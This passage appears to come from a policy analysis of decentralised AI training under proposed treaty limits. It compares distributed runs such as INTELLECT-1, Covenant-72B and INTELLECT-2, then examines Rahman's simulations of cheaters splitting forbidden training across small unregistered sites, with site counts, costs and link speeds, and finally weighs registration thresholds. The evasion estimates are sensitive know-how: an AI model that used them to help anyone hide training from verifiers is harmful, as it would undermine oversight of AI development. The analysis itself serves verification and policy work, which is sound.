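INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, a test of exam questions with four possible answers each, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% and LLaMA-7B 35.1%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B 78.2%. INTELLECT-1 had about 40% more parameters and newer training text, so it should probably have done better. On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates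 that INTELLECT-1's overall ability is about the same as that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used similar compute. These comparisons are too loose to show whether dispersal wasted 5% of the compute or half of it.

In tests by Lidin and colleagues, Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. LLaMA-2-7B, which used less than a third as much compute, beat it on all seven benchmarks. Consilience used DeMo, a method that exchanges compressed updates after every step instead of waiting for many steps. The poor scores might come from this method, the training text or the settings. The run was still in progress, and the testers worked for a rival project. Even so, a network can evidently stay online through a trillion tokens and still produce a poor model.

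Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a dispersed run can produce a large, useful model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with about 1.7 times as much compute. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%) and on several other tests of everyday reasoning. After further training as a chatbot, it scored 63.9% on a set of school maths problems, while K2, a centrally trained model of similar size and compute, scored 79.0%.

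The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B. Its developers used text collections that appeared after LLaMA-2, and they finished training on higher-quality text that included instructions, code and maths. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training choices, more than the slow network, explain where their model was weaker, but the same factors could also explain where it was stronger. Without a copy of the model trained centrally on the same text, nobody can tell how much quality this run lost to dispersal.

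### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths exercises, and training then makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, and the machines that do it don't need to exchange data with each other.

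*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that Prime Intellect carried out over the internet in 2025. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A central cluster did the training, while contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems at every step. The cluster then sent out the new version of the model as a 62-gigabyte file, and each transfer took 14 minutes on average. The answers sent back came to perhaps a few hundred megabytes of text for the whole network.

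Machines kept writing answers with a model two or more steps out of date instead of waiting for the new version. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a lag of up to four steps did no visible harm. The cluster needed about 22 minutes for its own part of each step, so the new version was broadcast almost entirely while all the chips were busy anyway.

The contributors did four to four and a half times as much computation as the central cluster. They also needed much less memory, because a machine that only generates answers can store the model at 2 bytes per parameter instead of 12. Sixteen H100s could therefore hold a model of around 600 billion parameters instead of 100 billion.

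Rules that legislators wrote with pretraining in mind work poorly for runs like INTELLECT-2. An inspector who counted only the central cluster's training steps would miss about four-fifths of the compute, so a training threshold has to specify whether generated answers count towards the total. A limit on cluster size is also weaker, because it constrains only the central trainer. A cluster just under the limit could direct a run five times larger than it could carry out alone. Definitions that rely on fast links would not cover the sites that generate answers for training, which do much the same work as sites that serve a chatbot to customers.

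Reinforcement learning still needs a pretrained model, so limiting pretraining remains partly effective. But a cheater who already has a strong model can skip pretraining, the stage that needs the most communication. Rahman's threat model leaves out reinforcement learning because it is easier to disperse. This omission is reasonable for finding the hardest part of cheating, but it matters more as developers devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning.

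INTELLECT-2 is only modest evidence that such a run would be worth the trouble. Its score on a 2024 maths competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but it became slightly worse at following instructions. The starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster, according to Epoch AI.

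### Companies that join large data centres

Large AI companies also train across several sites, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for their biggest runs. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* quotes a report in which Google says it trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, connected by its own network, which was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, writes that Google could link its data centres in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model with several gigawatts of power. The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

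In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which Sevilla and Troynikov treat as the largest training run so far.

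The design uses plain data parallelism, with an exchange after every step, and it works because of the enormous bandwidth:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million steps, so each may take about 4.8 seconds.
- To keep the delay to 5%, each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second.
- One gradient at 16 bits per parameter is about 1.1 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits a second carries it in 190 milliseconds, and the signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre.

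The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres, which would be roughly $90 billion for construction and $150 billion for the computers.

Even the smallest site in this design has about 110,000 chips, so its fibre is a minor expense. But buried fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre to install, so ten kilometres would cost roughly as much as the chips at a site with sixteen H100s. Small sites would therefore have to use existing connections, which are millions of times slower than those in the design, and would need the low-communication methods that the large companies can do without. Sevilla and Troynikov note that a run with more than a thousand sites would need different strategies. They see little advantage in very small data centres, except perhaps for concealment.

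A verifier could also easily find the 23 sites, because each uses as much power as a small city. However, the company projects show that distance alone is no obstacle. NVIDIA, for example, tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A government that already had fast fibre between a few undeclared, medium-sized sites would avoid most of the quality loss that comes with DiLoCo.

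### How fast the open runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest projects training models over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest still used roughly 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised runs, whose compute was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

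The trend starts from a tiny base, though, and recent runs fall below it. Covenant-72B appeared about sixteen months after INTELLECT-1 and used 8 times as much compute, but growth of 20 times a year would have meant about 50 times as much. The actual increase is close to 5 times a year, which would leave the gap to the frontier unchanged. Pluralis-8B, published in July 2026, used less compute than INTELLECT-1. Two or three runs are too few to establish whether the trend has slowed, and a single large one could restore it.

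The gap between distributed networks and frontier data centres may also be wider than Epoch AI's comparison suggests. Epoch AI put the largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and timings in the report on Covenant-72B imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' theoretical maximum.

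Epoch AI doubts that these networks will reach the frontier this decade, but bandwidth is not its main reason. It estimates that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's network to train a model 8 times larger. Since larger models also need more text, the run would have used 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with training could multiply compute by another 4. Together, these changes could bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

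The harder problem is gathering enough chips, and Epoch AI estimates what is possible from earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a 100-day run would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the level of GPT-4. This is a generous estimate, since real training gets well under half of a chip's rated speed. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, have built up equipment worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It doesn't expect leading companies to join them, because those companies can afford more efficient data centres.

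### Which limits also bind a state

Most of these doubts are about recruiting participants, which a state that owns its chips doesn't need to do. It also doesn't need surplus participants like those in Covenant-72B, which had over 40% more active than it used. And it would have less reason to prefer efficient data centres, because a treaty would expose the largest ones to inspection.

Splitting a training run across sites lowers model quality for a state as much as for a start-up. In the DiLoCo experiments, going from one replica to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that if the penalty kept growing at the same rate, a run with 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times as much compute as a centralised one. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight replicas, and no open run is close enough to that scale to test it.

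A state also has to obtain the chips, and how much this constrains it depends on what it wants to train. A run the size of Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 40,000 H100s a year at 40% of their rated speed. At sixteen chips per site, that is 2,500 sites before any overhead from dispersal. At that scale, a government would find it almost as hard as volunteers would to gather enough hardware, especially if other countries are counting chips.

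The MIRI draft's limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is 500 times lower. At the pace implied by the Covenant-72B report, the network that trained the model would have reached that limit in less than six months, with an average of 17 participants whose work counted.

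## Simulations of large runs on small unregistered sites

Nobody has yet done a training run as large as a treaty would forbid by spreading it across sites too small to require registration. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator of such runs and published the results in May 2026. The simulator extrapolates from losses measured in DiLoCo experiments to larger models and more sites, then searches for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of training. Its estimates of sites and costs are the most detailed available, but they include no new measurements of training, so their accuracy depends on the extrapolation.

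Each simulated site follows Rahman's threat model, with a link of 100 megabits a second and at most 16 H100-equivalents. A run may last up to 740 days. Link latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes minutes.

### From raw operations to useful training

The simulator counts the operations that the chips apply to training and then makes two deductions. The first is for the inefficiency of dispersal and gives what Rahman calls local-equivalent compute:

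C_local = C_throughput × η

C_throughput is the raw count and η is a number between 0 and 1. An η of 0.5 means that a single cluster could have trained equally well with half the operations. Four factors multiply to give η:

- η_H covers the gaps between exchanges. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps cost about 9%.
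- η_comp covers compression. The simulator shrinks updates 150-fold and deducts only 1% for it, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
- η_rep covers the averaging of replicas that have drifted apart. Rahman's example is two replicas whose losses descend along parallel valleys, so that their average may land on the hill between. This is the largest deduction in most of the runs, with values from 0.90 down to 0.15.
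- η_act applies only when several sites share one replica in a pipeline and have to compress the activations they pass along.

The second deduction is for a model of the wrong size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can spend it on more parameters or on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as the Chinchilla rule. (Rahman's figures work out at about 26.) A small site can't keep to this balance in a very large run, because its memory limits the number of parameters. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, which the simulator fills with a model of 91 billion parameters. Any further compute has to go into more text, and each additional trillion tokens helps a model of fixed size less. The quality-adjusted compute is therefore

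C_quality = C_local × χ

where χ falls below 1 as the model becomes more overtrained. C_quality is the compute that an unconstrained developer with one cluster would need for an equally good model.

### How long a run can usefully last

The limit of 740 days comes from a formula that Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2022. If chips and methods keep improving, a developer who starts too early gets stuck with old ones, and a rival who starts later can overtake. Suppose that improvements in hardware, software and budgets together make training more productive at a continuous rate g per year. A run that must end on a given date and starts T years earlier uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Its total output is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Splitting g into its three parts gives

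T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

for hardware, software and investment. At today's rates, chips offer 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, algorithms become 3 times as efficient, and spending on frontier models grows 3.5-fold. The formula then gives about four and a half months. For a world under the MIRI draft, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, after consulting the draft's authors, and gets 740 days.

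The 50% for software is more than four-fifths of the total. The draft treaty aims to stop algorithmic progress completely, and if it succeeded, the same formula would allow runs of about eleven years. So the more the treaty slows algorithmic progress, the longer a cheater can usefully train on old hardware. In practice, a cheater would probably end a run for fear of discovery long before technical progress made it obsolete.

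### Sites and costs

The table gives the cheapest configuration that Rahman found for each target. The compute figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates. The GH200 is an NVIDIA chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory, and the A100 is an older, slower NVIDIA chip.

| Target | Sites | Chips per site | Parameters | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
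|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 2 | 16 H100 | 91 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3's compute | 7 | 16 GH200 | 160 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | 16 GH200 | 160 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| GPT-4's compute | 101 | 16 GH200 | 160 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
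| Llama 3.1-405B's compute | 625 | 50 A100 | 250 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| GPT-5's compute | 2,880 | 16 H100 | 180 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 180 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The costs include chips, servers and networking, which together come to about twice the price of the chips alone. They exclude electricity, premises and staff. In the last two rows, each pair of sites shares one replica, so the model can be twice as large as one H100 site could hold.

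Two small sites are enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit, and they cost less than many companies spend on a single server room. Going from 34 sites to 4,706, however, costs about 124 times as much and raises quality-adjusted compute only 3.3-fold. The largest run trains its model on 51 times the optimal amount of text.

The quality-adjusted column doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that evaders could train models "as capable as current frontier models". Its highest value, 2.1 × 10²⁵, equals the estimated compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and is about a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's. An evader using better algorithms than OpenAI had then would get a better model than GPT-4, but frontier developers have those algorithms too.

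Rahman points out that the adjustment penalizes mildly overtrained models too heavily. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is trained. This may justify the sevenfold overtraining in the 34-site run, but it hardly justifies overtraining by a factor of 51.

### How many extra chips dispersal takes

Rahman doesn't report the dispersal overhead directly, but simple arithmetic on the published tables gives it.

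A site with 16 H100s is rated at 3.2 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that for 740 days, the site performs 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Two sites perform 1.62 × 10²⁴, and multiplying by the stated η of 0.80 gives 1.29 × 10²⁴, which matches the first row of the table. The same 40% reproduces each of the first five rows. A single cluster would lose nothing to dispersal, so the overhead is the number of operations the chips could have performed in one cluster divided by the local-equivalent compute.

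| Target | Sites | Stated η | Overhead implied by η | Actual overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 35 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 38 |

In the last two rows, the chips do only a fifteenth of the work they could. The overtraining figures show the same gap. At 10²⁶ FLOP, those figures correspond to about 235 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ raw operations, while 75,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed could have performed 3.8 × 10²⁷.

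The most likely reason is that the paired sites spend most of their time waiting for each other's activations. In an example from Pluralis, a 7.5-billion-parameter model's uncompressed activations for one passage of about 4,000 tokens take 5 seconds to cross a 100-megabit-per-second link. With 32 layers on separate machines, a single forward pass takes about three minutes, although one H100 could do all the arithmetic in a fraction of a second. Avraham and colleagues simulated slow connections for 16 machines in one stage of a pipeline, and throughput fell once sending the data took longer than computing it.

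Rahman's bandwidth figures allow a further check of this explanation. With links of 10 megabits a second, the simulator again chooses pairs of sites, this time with a model of 310 billion parameters. The chips then do about 1/106 of the work they could. Links ten times slower should make the waiting ten times longer, but a larger model does more computing for each number it sends, as the work on SWARM showed, which should reduce the waiting by about 30%. Together these effects predict a 104-fold slowdown, close to the 106-fold slowdown in the table. The paper doesn't report how long the chips wait, so the explanation remains an inference, but a fairly safe one.

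This makes the figure of 38 sensitive to how much the activations sent between sites can be compressed. At full speed, a pair of H100 sites would process about 23,000 tokens a second. If a model of 180 billion parameters sends around 14,000 activations per token at 16 bits each, the pair needs about 5.3 gigabits a second in each direction, or 53 times what the link can carry. A 15-fold slowdown therefore suggests that the simulator compresses activations only three- or fourfold. Ramasinghe and colleagues reported 100-fold compression in much smaller models. If that worked at this size, the traffic would fit through the link, and the overhead would drop from 38 to perhaps single digits. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take several hundred sites instead of 4,706.

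The 4,706-site run would still produce a badly overtrained model. A single cluster of about 420 H100s could match that model's quality in the same 740 days by training a model of the right size. A cheater who had managed to hide 75,000 chips would therefore have good reason to look for a better use for them.

Crossing a legal training threshold with dispersed sites would cost much less than matching a central run of the same size, because the threshold counts every operation, including those that dispersal wastes, whereas Rahman's targets count only the useful ones. At 8.1 × 10²³ operations per site, 13 sites would perform 10²⁵ operations and 124 sites would perform 10²⁶. With GH200s, the hardware would cost about $12 million for 13 sites and $112 million for 124, compared with $31 million and $3.8 billion to match central runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

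The simulations use too high a chip speed, which lowers their site counts. They use 40% of an H100's 8-bit speed, which is 80% of its 16-bit speed, but INTELLECT-1's chips reached only 43% of their 16-bit speed even without communication delays. Developers can train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, but this less than doubles the speed because some calculations need more precision. If the chips ran at half the assumed speed, the 10²⁵ run would need about 100 sites and $90 million. The dispersal overhead for a given number of sites would stay about the same, since a central cluster would slow down equally.

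### Slower links and shorter runs

Rahman also varied the link speed for the target of 10²⁵ FLOP. The overhead column again comes from arithmetic.

| Link speed | Sites | Inner steps (H) | Overhead | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 3,082 | 4 | 250 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 megabits a second | 168 | 61 | 6.7 | $119 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 34 | 19 | 2.7 | $31 million |
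| 300 megabits a second | 23 | 7 | 1.9 | $19 million |
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 | 2 | 1.2 | $13 million |

Average home connections in the United States and China give nearly the same results as connections of 100 megabits a second, with 34 and 38 sites respectively. Their uploads are slower, at around 50 megabits a second, but their downloads are faster.

In the single-level runs, a slower link mostly lowers training quality and adds hardly any time. H rises almost exactly in inverse proportion to link speed, which suggests that the simulator lengthens the gaps between exchanges until each exchange can finish while training continues. The loss from long gaps is larger than the 2 to 10% that the paper gives for η_H. With the same 91-billion-parameter model, two sites with H = 18 get an η of 0.80, while sixteen sites with H = 2 get 0.82. The penalty for averaging replicas evidently also grows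 with H in the simulator, as one would expect if the replicas have more time to drift apart.

Once bandwidth falls to somewhere between 30 and 10 megabits a second, the gaps become so long that paired sites with mostly idle chips are cheaper than this workaround, and the cost rises 24-fold.

The link speed below which costs rise steeply depends on how much updates are compressed. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression and raised it to 150-fold after Covenant-72B appeared. With 16-fold compression, sending an update over a 100-megabit link would take as long as sending it over an 11-megabit link does with 150-fold compression, which is close to the point where costs rise steeply. The estimate of $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP therefore relies heavily on a single run's result, and that run's reported timings don't fit its reported link speeds.

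Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested low-communication training against an even tighter limit of one megabyte (8 megabits) a second, to see whether a verifier could let a declared cluster serve a model while preventing it from training one. On two servers with two A100s each, DiLoCo with 500 inner steps cut the traffic for an 8-billion-parameter model from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit remains effective against DiLoCo, since 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours to send at that speed. But they tested DiLoCo without strong compression. If a cheater could shrink the updates 150-fold, the same exchanges would take about 11 minutes in total. A limit of 8 megabits a second may therefore not be much of an obstacle to training a model this small.

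Shortening the run is much more expensive than Rahman suggests. Rahman writes that even in six months, the configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". But six months is about a quarter of 740 days, so each configuration would do about a quarter of the work. The two-site network would reach about 3 × 10²³ local-equivalent FLOP, well short of the MIRI draft's limit, and the 34-site network would reach 2.5 × 10²⁴, short of the EU's. To finish in six months, a cheater needs a network that could do four times as much work in 740 days. For 10²⁴ FLOP, that means about nine sites and $8 million. For 10²⁵ FLOP, it means a network slightly larger than the one in the Llama row, which would cost roughly $500 million, about 16 times as much as the 740-day run.

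Finishing a run sooner costs much more because it takes more sites, and adding sites makes every site less efficient. Running for longer avoids this loss. A cheater who fears discovery must choose between a small network that runs for two years and a large one that runs for six months, and either can expose the operation. Forcing cheaters to hurry helps verifiers a lot, at least for runs well above 10²⁴ FLOP.

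### Epoch AI's rougher estimate

Epoch AI's estimate that 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times the compute of a centralised run rests on a much simpler calculation. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, going from one replica to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Eight is three doublings, and 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, so the penalty at 10,000 replicas is

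1.5^(13.3/3) ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive and adds that a developer could make up for the loss with a longer run or more hardware.

The same rule gives an overhead of 2.0 for 34 replicas and 3.5 for 625, compared with 2.7 and 6.6 in Rahman's results. Part of the difference arises because Rahman also deducts for compression and for the gaps that slow links require. Epoch AI's factor of 6 covers averaging alone and assumes that every site can hold the full model, which is not true in Rahman's largest runs.

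Both estimates rest largely on the same data, which can be extrapolated in very different ways. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, with loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where M is the number of replicas. This formula implies a compute penalty of about a factor of 9 at 10,000 replicas. They also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and these curves converge as models grow. The curves for one and eight replicas meet at about 26 billion parameters, which would mean no penalty for the models in Rahman's table.

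Having no penalty at all is the least plausible of these outcomes. For 10 billion parameters, the separate curves predict 0.2% higher loss with four replicas than with one, but Charles and colleagues measured 0.5%. The penalty shrinks with model size, but apparently more slowly than the curves predict.

With only two replicas, however, the simulator probably deducts too much compute. It deducts a fifth for two sites training a 91-billion-parameter model, but Charles and colleagues found that a 10-billion-parameter model reached the same loss with two replicas as with one.

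Experiments with more replicas show that the penalty also depends on how the sites exchange updates. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, replaced the central average with gossip. Each replica sends a small selection of its parameters to a few others, and the partners change every round. With a model of 134 million parameters, going from 8 to 128 replicas raised the loss by 1.3% or 10.3%, depending on how many partners each replica had. By the scaling curves of Charles and colleagues, these increases correspond to about 1.3 and 8 times as much compute. Epoch AI's rule would give 1.7 times for the same increase in replicas. The model is tiny, and averaging harms large models less, but the result shows that good design can prevent most of the penalty and that a formula based on M alone can't predict it.

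### Beyond the tested range

Rahman acknowledges that the simulator extrapolates far beyond its data. The main factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, and the largest simulated networks have up to 250 times as many replicas. Losses in pipelines are especially uncertain. With each replica split over eight sites and pessimistic values for compression, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network falls by 49%. The Chinchilla rule adds uncertainty in either direction, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to runs of up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

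The runs at the bottom of the table require much less extrapolation than those at the top. Two and seven replicas are well within the tested range, and 34 is only twice its maximum. The smallest simulated model has 91 billion parameters, not much more than Covenant-72B's 72 billion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary that appeared before the paper, says that a distributed run would need "tens of thousands of nodes". But the largest network in the paper has 4,706 nodes, and the runs closest to the tested range have a few dozen at most. Arguments that such a network could never stay secret are weaker if they assume tens of thousands of nodes.

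Text is a harder constraint than the paper implies. Rahman assumes that the cheater never has to repeat any, and says that the largest runs imply tens of trillions of tokens. Dividing the raw operations by 6 × N gives higher figures:

- about 3 trillion tokens for the 10²⁴ run;
- 29 trillion for the 10²⁵ run;
- 166 trillion for the run with Llama 3.1-405B's compute;
- 235 trillion for the 10²⁶ run.

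By the same formula, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 16 trillion tokens. The dispersed version needs over ten times as many because its model is smaller and most of its operations are wasted. A cheater would have to train the model on the same text many times, with less benefit each time, so even the quality-adjusted figures are probably too high for networks of hundreds of sites.

The memory limit also excludes the large mixture-of-experts models that frontier developers use, which send each token through only part of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and its training compute depends on the smaller number. This design gives better results for the same compute but needs much more memory than a single small site has. The seven sites in the table match DeepSeek-V3's training compute with a conventional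 model of 160 billion parameters, so they would not necessarily match its performance. *FoMoE* (2026) explores how sites could train a mixture-of-experts model without each holding all of it, although its baseline tests used only small models and two to eight workers.

Hardware failures seem manageable by comparison. The published scenarios leave them out, though simulator users can explore them. Rahman cites Meta's record of 419 failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 544 chips in the 34-site network would have a failure every four days, which a small team could handle if the sites aren't too far apart. The 4,706-site network would have one every 40 minutes.

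The simulator covers only pretraining, so it leaves out some of the easiest ways to cheat. The MIRI draft also bans fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. At the speed Rahman assumes, one site with 16 H100s would reach that limit in about three months, without a network between sites or any dispersal overhead. A government that already has a strong model might prefer to fine-tune it this way, or to spread reinforcement learning over several sites, rather than train a new model from scratch.

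### Which estimates hold up

The finding that matters most for the MIRI draft holds even under assumptions less favorable to the cheater. If the chips reach only 40% of their 16-bit speed, dispersal wastes 60% of the operations instead of 20%, and the cheater wants to finish in six months, each site contributes 4 × 10²² useful operations. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then needs 25 sites and about $20 million of hardware. This is more than ten times the published price, but still trivial for a government and affordable for many companies.

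The estimate for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, 34 sites and $31 million, is accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten. It assumes two undisturbed years, 150-fold compression and fast 8-bit training. A more cautious or less skilled cheater would need 100 to 700 sites and might spend half a billion dollars. A large state could afford this, but it would be difficult to hide the chips, up to about 35,000 A100s, from a careful national count.

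The figures for 10²⁶ FLOP could be too high or too low, so a verifier shouldn't rely on them. Better compression of activations could cut the cost of the run by a large factor, while a shortage of text could make the result worse than the simulator predicts. The limit on quality is more reliable than the limit on cost because it follows from how little memory each site has. It would weaken if the threshold allowed larger sites, or if many sites could split a model between them without slowing down.

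## Where to set the registration threshold

Governments and researchers have proposed very different thresholds for registering a cluster. The American rules of 2023 and 2024 applied to clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The MIRI draft applies to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a limit about 6,300 times lower. (This difference is closer to four orders of magnitude than to the three Rahman reports.) According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips needed to reach the American threshold would cost more than $3 billion.

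| Text | Training threshold (FLOP) | Cluster threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁰ operations a second, links above 100 gigabits a second | rescinded in January 2025 |
| Proposed US reporting rule (2024) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ operations a second, links above 300 gigabits a second | lapsed with the order |
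| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | none | law |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | none | law |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | 10²² for monitoring, 10²³ for further training of existing models, 10²⁴ for a ban | 16 H100-equivalents | proposal |

The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The proposal lapsed with the 2023 order two months later. A newer order, 14409, expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not require licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

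The European and Californian thresholds apply to models rather than hardware. A developer in the EU has to carry out safety evaluations for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer in California has to publish safety information and report incidents for a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. Rahman mentions no hardware register under either law, so regulators depend on developers to report their own training runs.

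One provision of the 2023 order, on foreign customers who train models on American cloud services, would have missed a run of any size if it was split between two data centres. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, cloud companies were to report such a customer's model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and used machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" (Federal Register, 2023).

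The American threshold was also imprecise about what counts as an operation. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so 10²⁰ operations a second could mean 101,000 H100s or half that number. The MIRI draft avoids this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so an H100 gets the same rating for 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second as for 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones.

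### From a FLOP limit to a number of chips

The time that an unregistered cluster needs to reach a training threshold is

T = C / (n × r × u)

where C is the training threshold in FLOP, n the number of chips, r the rated speed of each chip and u the share of that speed that training actually achieves.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training and a utilisation of 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Rahman's simulator uses a more cautious 40%, which raises these times to about 9 days and 2.5 years. If the chips train in 16-bit arithmetic and reach 43% of their rated speed, as INTELLECT-1's did without communication delays, 10²⁴ FLOP takes nearly five years.

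The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training reaches the legal limit almost twice as fast with the same chips.

The same formula gives a chip count if one starts from the time that a run should take:

n = C / (r × u × T)

One H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit speed performs about 5 × 10²² operations in two years. To finish in that time, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 20 chips, a run of 10²⁵ needs 200, and a run of 10²⁶ needs 2,000. By this reasoning, a register meant to support California's threshold would have to cover clusters of 2,000 H100s, while the American rules started at 50,000 or 100,000.

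The registration threshold determines only how many sites a cheater with several clusters needs for the run. The table uses 8-bit training at 40% utilisation and counts every operation, as the legal thresholds do.

| Largest unregistered cluster | Time for one cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Clusters for 10²⁴ in two years | Clusters for 10²⁵ | Clusters for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 5 years | 3 | 25 | 250 |
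| 16 H100s | 2.5 years | 2 | 13 | 125 |
| 64 H100s | 7.5 months | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| 1,000 H100s | 2 weeks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The simulations found that matching the quality of a centrally trained model takes more sites, but these numbers are the right ones for judging whether a registration threshold protects a legal limit. A 16-chip threshold gives weak protection to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, moderate protection to 10²⁵ and fairly strong protection to 10²⁶.

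### The objection that 16 is too low

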